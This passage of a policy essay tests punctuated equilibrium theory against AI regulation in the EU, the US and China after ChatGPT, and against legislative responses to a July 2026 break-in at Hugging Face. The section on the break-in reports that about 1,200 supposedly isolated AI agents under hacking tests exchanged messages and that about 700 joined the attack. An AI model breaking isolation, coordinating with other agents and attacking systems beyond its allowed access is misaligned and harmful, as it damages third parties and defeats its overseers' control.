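Under the theory, we would expect a change in how legislators understood AI. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer looked for one in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the German research institute CAIS, reports that the Parliament's narratives stayed largely the same even after ChatGPT's release. Throughout the period, the Parliament expressed confidence that politicians could govern AI effectively and called for coordinated regulation.

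This finding is hard for the theory to explain if the general-purpose rules were a punctuation, because policy would have changed suddenly without a change of image. I think the rules were more likely a substantial addition to a reform already under way. The Parliament already wanted to regulate AI, and ChatGPT gave it an urgent new case to apply that view to. However, the study covers only one institution, and the image of AI may have changed more in the Council or among the public.

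The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, a date the Act had fixed two years earlier. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal from the market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office, the Commission body that does this work, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Uuk puts the Office's total staff at more than 125, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National governments are further behind. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026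 only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

Meanwhile the EU postponed much of the original Act. The Commission proposed an amending law, the AI Omnibus, in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The amendment also eased duties for some businesses, but it added prohibitions, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Gao reports that the prohibitions cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

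The official image of the Act changed during this retreat. In 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described the Act as carrying European values into a new era, but she later praised an environment friendly to innovation (Schaefer, *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law*, 2026). The theory's link between image and policy therefore fits the loosening of the Act better than its expansion after ChatGPT.

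### The United States

In 2023 the United States looked as if it might be at the start of a punctuation. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that regulation was essential. In October President Biden signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to write AI standards and required companies training the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Members of the 2023–24 Congress introduced at least 150 AI-related bills but passed no comprehensive AI law.

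President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Low institutional friction helps to explain why the order was so easy to revoke. A president can issue or revoke an executive order alone. If Congress had passed the same requirements as a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal them.

The image of AI regulation had begun to change before the election. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says that fears about humanity's survival were central to policy debate in 2023, and that within fifteen months of the Senate hearing Altman was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. A supporter of the theory could say that the change in image preceded the change in policy.

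A change of party explains the revocation more simply. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order, and they won the election. R Street Institute's *Shutdown could delay Congress 'getting serious' about AI policy* also interprets state policy in partisan terms. It quotes a warning that, if Congress did not act, Democratic governors would set rules for the whole country based on Biden's agenda. Lewallen (2024), in *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking*, gives a more general reason to take party seriously. Changes in Congress in the 1990s made specialist policymaking more partisan and made it easier for the majority's leaders to enact their agenda, which disrupted the incremental lawmaking that the theory expects between punctuations.

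Party explains much less of what happened in California. In 2024 a legislature with a large Democratic majority passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without regard to how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. No election changed who governed the state between the two decisions. Incrementalists would recognise this process, in which opponents blocked a large change and a moderate version passed on the second attempt.

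Party affiliation also doesn't explain the Senate's vote on state AI laws. In May 2025 the Republican-controlled House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate, also Republican-controlled, voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The vote kept the states available as venues for people who had failed to get a law from Congress, though it created no new rules. Republicans were still divided when the White House later published a framework for federal AI legislation, with Axios' *AI+ Government* reporting disagreements among them over AI's effects on voters and children.

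Partisan turnover is thus the best explanation for the White House's reversal, but it explains the other policy changes poorly. It also overlaps with competing theories, since Kingdon counted a change of administration among the events that open a policy window. Partisan turnover may become more important. Jacobson and colleagues find that opportunities for bipartisan AI laws narrowed after 2022, as lobbying became better coordinated and legislators moved from vague principles to stronger regulation.

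### China

China's main rules on synthetic content, such as deepfakes, cannot have been a response to ChatGPT. The government published a draft in January 2022 and issued the final rules on 25 November, five days before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT later prompted a further set of rules for generative AI, which regulators published as a strict draft in April 2023 and in a softer final version in July.

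That softening fits the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), which describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as moving in cycles between control and growth. After ChatGPT's release, China's leaders gave priority to economic growth. When the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that it could compete with the best American models, the leaders became more confident and promised to improve the country's AI laws. A cycle in which each phase corrects the previous one looks more like negative feedback than like a long period of stability followed by sudden change.

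The largest data set on the subject comes from Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*. They trained a language model to classify whether a later government directive continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed an earlier one, or dealt with a different policy. On 1,000 expert-labelled pairs, the model matched the experts' labels about as well as two experts matched each other. They then applied it to about 66,000 pairs of Chinese AI-policy directives from 1980 to 2024. The later directive broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one in 9.7% of national pairs, 7.6% of ministerial pairs and 1.6% of provincial pairs. For the period since Xi Jinping took power, the model labelled 1,147 directives as broadening the earlier policy, 86 as narrowing it and 18 as reversing it.

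These figures do not directly test the theory, even if they seem to show long stability with rare change. The model records the direction of a change but not its size, so a small extension of a subsidy and a sweeping new licensing system both count as one broadening. Without sizes, there is no distribution from which to calculate kurtosis. The era totals also combine 2013 to 2024, so they cannot show whether change accelerated after ChatGPT's release.

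The percentages also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the pairs. Most pairs that showed no change were about two different policies, so they are not evidence of stability. If we leave those out, the later directive changed the earlier policy in about half of the remaining national and ministerial pairs and about a quarter of the provincial ones, so the levels of government still differ. We would expect this difference if central leaders make most of the changes and provinces mostly carry them out, but that is a common view of Chinese government and does not depend on punctuated equilibrium.

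### Attention, image, venue and binding output

Attention to AI clearly rose. Members of a single Congress introduced about as many AI bills in two years as all the state legislatures combined had introduced in the previous four. Introducing a bill takes little effort, though, so the number of bills may overstate the rise.

The evidence on AI's policy image is mixed. The dominant view of AI changed quickly in Washington and London, but not in the European Parliament. In Washington, the concern about safety faded within about two years, before Congress had written it into law.

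Changes in policy venues were more durable. The EU created the AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and American states became the main source of AI law because Congress did not act. The American AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, continued after the change of government, but its name became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without the word "safety".

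The binding measures adopted after ChatGPT's release only partly support the theory. By November 2024, the EU had adopted the AI Act, China had issued its rules for generative AI, Biden's order was in force, and Colorado had passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. Only the Chinese rules and the EU's stricter duties for general-purpose models obviously owe much to ChatGPT. Biden's order is no longer in force, and *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a legal notice saying that Colorado has repealed and replaced its law. ChatGPT's release brought a sudden rise in attention, but the laws that followed look more like a series of moderate, partly reversible steps than a single break.

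## What did the 2026 Hugging Face break-in change?

In July 2026, some of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

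The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event better than ChatGPT's release does, because it was sudden and did harm. However, its direct victim was one technology company, and nobody died. Birkland's two-year limit runs until July 2028, so any verdict now is provisional.

### The responses from July to December

- 23 July: Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the news. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes it as a way for the government to shut down or restrict risky models. It would bind AI companies, but Congress has not enacted it.
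- 3 September: Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that it would have a federal agency write security standards for AI agents. Most organisations could ignore the standards, though federal contractors would come under pressure to meet them. Congress has not enacted this bill either.
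- 9 September: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which are now law. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, with a deadline of January 2028. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and stops unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers.
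- 10 September: Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI's part in the break-in, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story, covers both requests. Neither creates a new legal duty for AI companies.
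- 10 to 29 September: News emerged that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating an AI safety bill. It would have bound developers, but the talks had stalled by 29 September.
- 29 September: AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is in effect, but its commitments are voluntary.
- 16 November: California sued OpenAI. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit will bind OpenAI only if the state wins or the company settles.
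- 3 December: The White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. No statute requires any of this.

Only the two California laws are both enacted and binding, and they mainly impose duties on a state agency and auditors. Neither makes developers build a kill switch, which the vetoed SB 1047 would have required.

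### How much did the break-in cause?

The break-in had little influence on the California laws. It did not put them on the agenda, because legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025, about seventeen months earlier. California legislators often rewrite bills late in a session, though, so news of the break-in may have affected the final wording or won a few votes.

Federal policymakers were already acting on AI. In early June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also cites a frontier safety bill passed in Illinois and calls the period unusually active.

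The Obernolte–Trahan draft already dealt with catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage the risk that a model kills or injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. They could owe up to $1 million for each day they broke the rules. In return, the federal law would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Safety groups objected to that exchange in June and still objected in September.

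In July the draft became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has a printing date of 22 July, the day before Lieu and Moran unveiled their bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the new text, notes that companies would now have 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. The sponsors may have shortened the deadline because of the break-in, since a single number can be changed quickly even in a bill that took months to write, but the dates are also consistent with a change made for other reasons.

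A later proposal to amend the bill is easier to attribute to the break-in. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who had helped release the June draft, wanted to add rules on containing models because of it. ChatGPT affected the EU AI Act in much the same way.

The Senate talks had a different trigger. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was resigning from Anthropic because the companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. LaCasse reports that sources told the news site Semafor the resignation was the main motive for the talks, though LaCasse's own headline attributes Congress's interest in AI to autonomous cyberattacks. But Senate aides told Roll Call that the bill built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had got through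 a committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

The timing of other responses also suggests that the resignation mattered more than the break-in. Sabin wrote on 3 September, about six weeks after the break-in became public, that Washington had been slow to respond. Within two days of Coxon's announcement, Hawley and Van Hollen had written to OpenAI and the Senate talks were in the news. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links several new bipartisan efforts, and new interest in older bills, to warnings from current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees that week. Congress usually takes a long August break, though, so some of the September activity would probably have happened without Coxon.

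The two events may have reinforced each other. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used the new alarm to demand a vote on a bill they had introduced in 2025. Their letter cited recent hacking by swarms of agents, which they said had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. A researcher's abstract warning is easier to believe soon after a concrete incident, and an insider's resignation draws new attention to the incident. Kingdon expected events to combine in this way. Dissent by insiders also helped turn opinion against nuclear power.

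On this evidence, the break-in led to Hawley's investigation and California's lawsuit, since both are about the attack itself. It probably also prompted the Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, although the idea of a legally required kill switch goes back at least to SB 1047 in 2024. It may have sped up the FRONTIER Act and made some of its terms stricter. SB 813, AB 1405 and the fight over preemption would very likely have happened anyway.

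The cause of the accord is less clear. Its voluntary approach continues that of the June executive order, and in August the White House had shown some technology companies the outline of a framework for reviewing models. But the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said only on 15 September, a week after Coxon's announcement, that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. The September alarm therefore seems to explain the accord's timing better than the July break-in does.

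### Why did Congress stall?

The Senate talks lost momentum in less than three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. By 16 September, the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said that no committee would act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said they still lacked bipartisan agreement on the bill.

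The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

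Institutional friction explains much of the difference between Congress and the bodies that acted. Trump could sign an accord without a vote. One party controlled both chambers of California's legislature and the governorship. A federal bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The House was also about to leave for a six-week recess. As the theory predicts, the bodies with less friction acted sooner and took smaller steps.

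Leaders' attention was also scarce, which is the bottleneck that Baumgartner and Jones describe. Roll Call reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week into the alarm. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, doubted that a bill would get a vote, citing the short calendar and other priorities.

A simpler explanation is that powerful people did not want a law. President Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" on 14 September and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Speaker Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. With both opposed, a bill might have failed even under much easier rules. But their opposition can't be the whole explanation, because Thune, who led the Senate, and Cruz,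 who chaired the relevant committee, were trying to write a bill and still could not reach agreement.

The stall fits punctuated equilibrium theory but provides almost no support for it, because the theory's defenders could have explained either outcome. They can say that friction has prevented change while pressure builds, but they could equally have called a quick law a punctuation.

The friction hypothesis makes a riskier prediction that, if pressure is building, the eventual federal law should be a much bigger change than anything the states have adopted. A modest federal law that copied existing state rules would favour incrementalism. The states' record already leans towards incrementalism, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that up to June 2026 the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored the industry's existing practice became law.

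### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they plan many bills on AI systems and data centres from January 2027, a sharp shift from a Republican Congress that mostly promoted AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the new majority is not good evidence that the break-in changed votes. It also makes the theory harder to test later, because a law passed in 2027 could be due to the election, the break-in, the resignation or some new event.

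The election only partly lowers friction. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, wrote on 19 November that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 needed to pass most bills or the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to push Congress towards lighter regulation, and welcomes this.

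Any bill that has not passed by early January will expire with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to start again. They also disagree about who should be in charge. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the most drastic plan, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, which includes a new government department. The main proposals would give authority over AI to four different departments:

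| Sponsors | Department in charge | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Commerce | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk; three-year preemption of state laws on AI development |
| Lieu and Moran | Homeland Security | Power to order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy | Federal testing of advanced AI, including for loss of control |
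| Casar and Sanders | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Ban on superintelligence; pause in advanced development until safety rules exist |

This is a contest over venue as well as rules. Trahan favored the Commerce Department, arguing that the public could see its work, whereas national security agencies would hide theirs. The choice would also affect the policy image, since a department that protects the country from attack will probably see AI differently from one that promotes business.

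Some members of Congress want to move AI policy to a new venue within Congress. On 29 September, the day the Senate talks stalled, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Lieu had privately proposed one for the House. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Hickenlooper also proposed one for the Senate and asked the next majority leader to have a plan for regulating AI on day one. He wanted rules to hold companies accountable and outside evaluation of models, and suggested that the Senate consider banning AI systems from improving themselves. He addressed the letter to Chuck Schumer and to Van Hollen, who had questioned OpenAI about the break-in, so AI had become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*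 (Associated Press, 2026) describes a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to set rules fast.

A select committee would be a new venue in the theory's sense only if it had authority to make decisions. Congress has often created select committees that could investigate and recommend but could not send bills to the floor. Hickenlooper wrote that the committee should have "power and resources", but also that it would complement existing committees and keep a spotlight on AI. If it only complemented them and kept a spotlight on AI, the Commerce Committee would still control the bills, and the new committee would mostly affect how much attention AI gets.

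### Scoring the episode

Attention rose sharply, at least in Washington. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate by mid-September, although some aimed to help the industry and some predated the break-in. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, reported by Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. But these polls measure opinion, and people can worry about AI without thinking about it much. Neither poll shows by itself that concern rose after July.

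AI's policy image is contested. The idea of agents escaping control entered letters and bills from both parties, and Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. In November Hickenlooper said the government should regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). But he also wanted to race China, and his letter to the candidates for leader listed jobs, energy bills and water before catastrophic risk and did not mention Hugging Face. Trump and Johnson, who mattered most for legislation, kept to an older image of AI as a source of growth and a race with China.

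Policy venues changed a little. A Senate subcommittee on disaster management claimed a role through Hawley's investigation, and California's lawsuit gave a court the chance to rule on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Private auditors will examine AI companies under the accord but have no legal authority over them. The select committees and the new department are still proposals.

The break-in has barely changed binding policy. As of 5 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the AI safety bills that followed it. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are binding, but legislators had introduced them long before the break-in. The White House accord is voluntary, so it does not count as binding policy.
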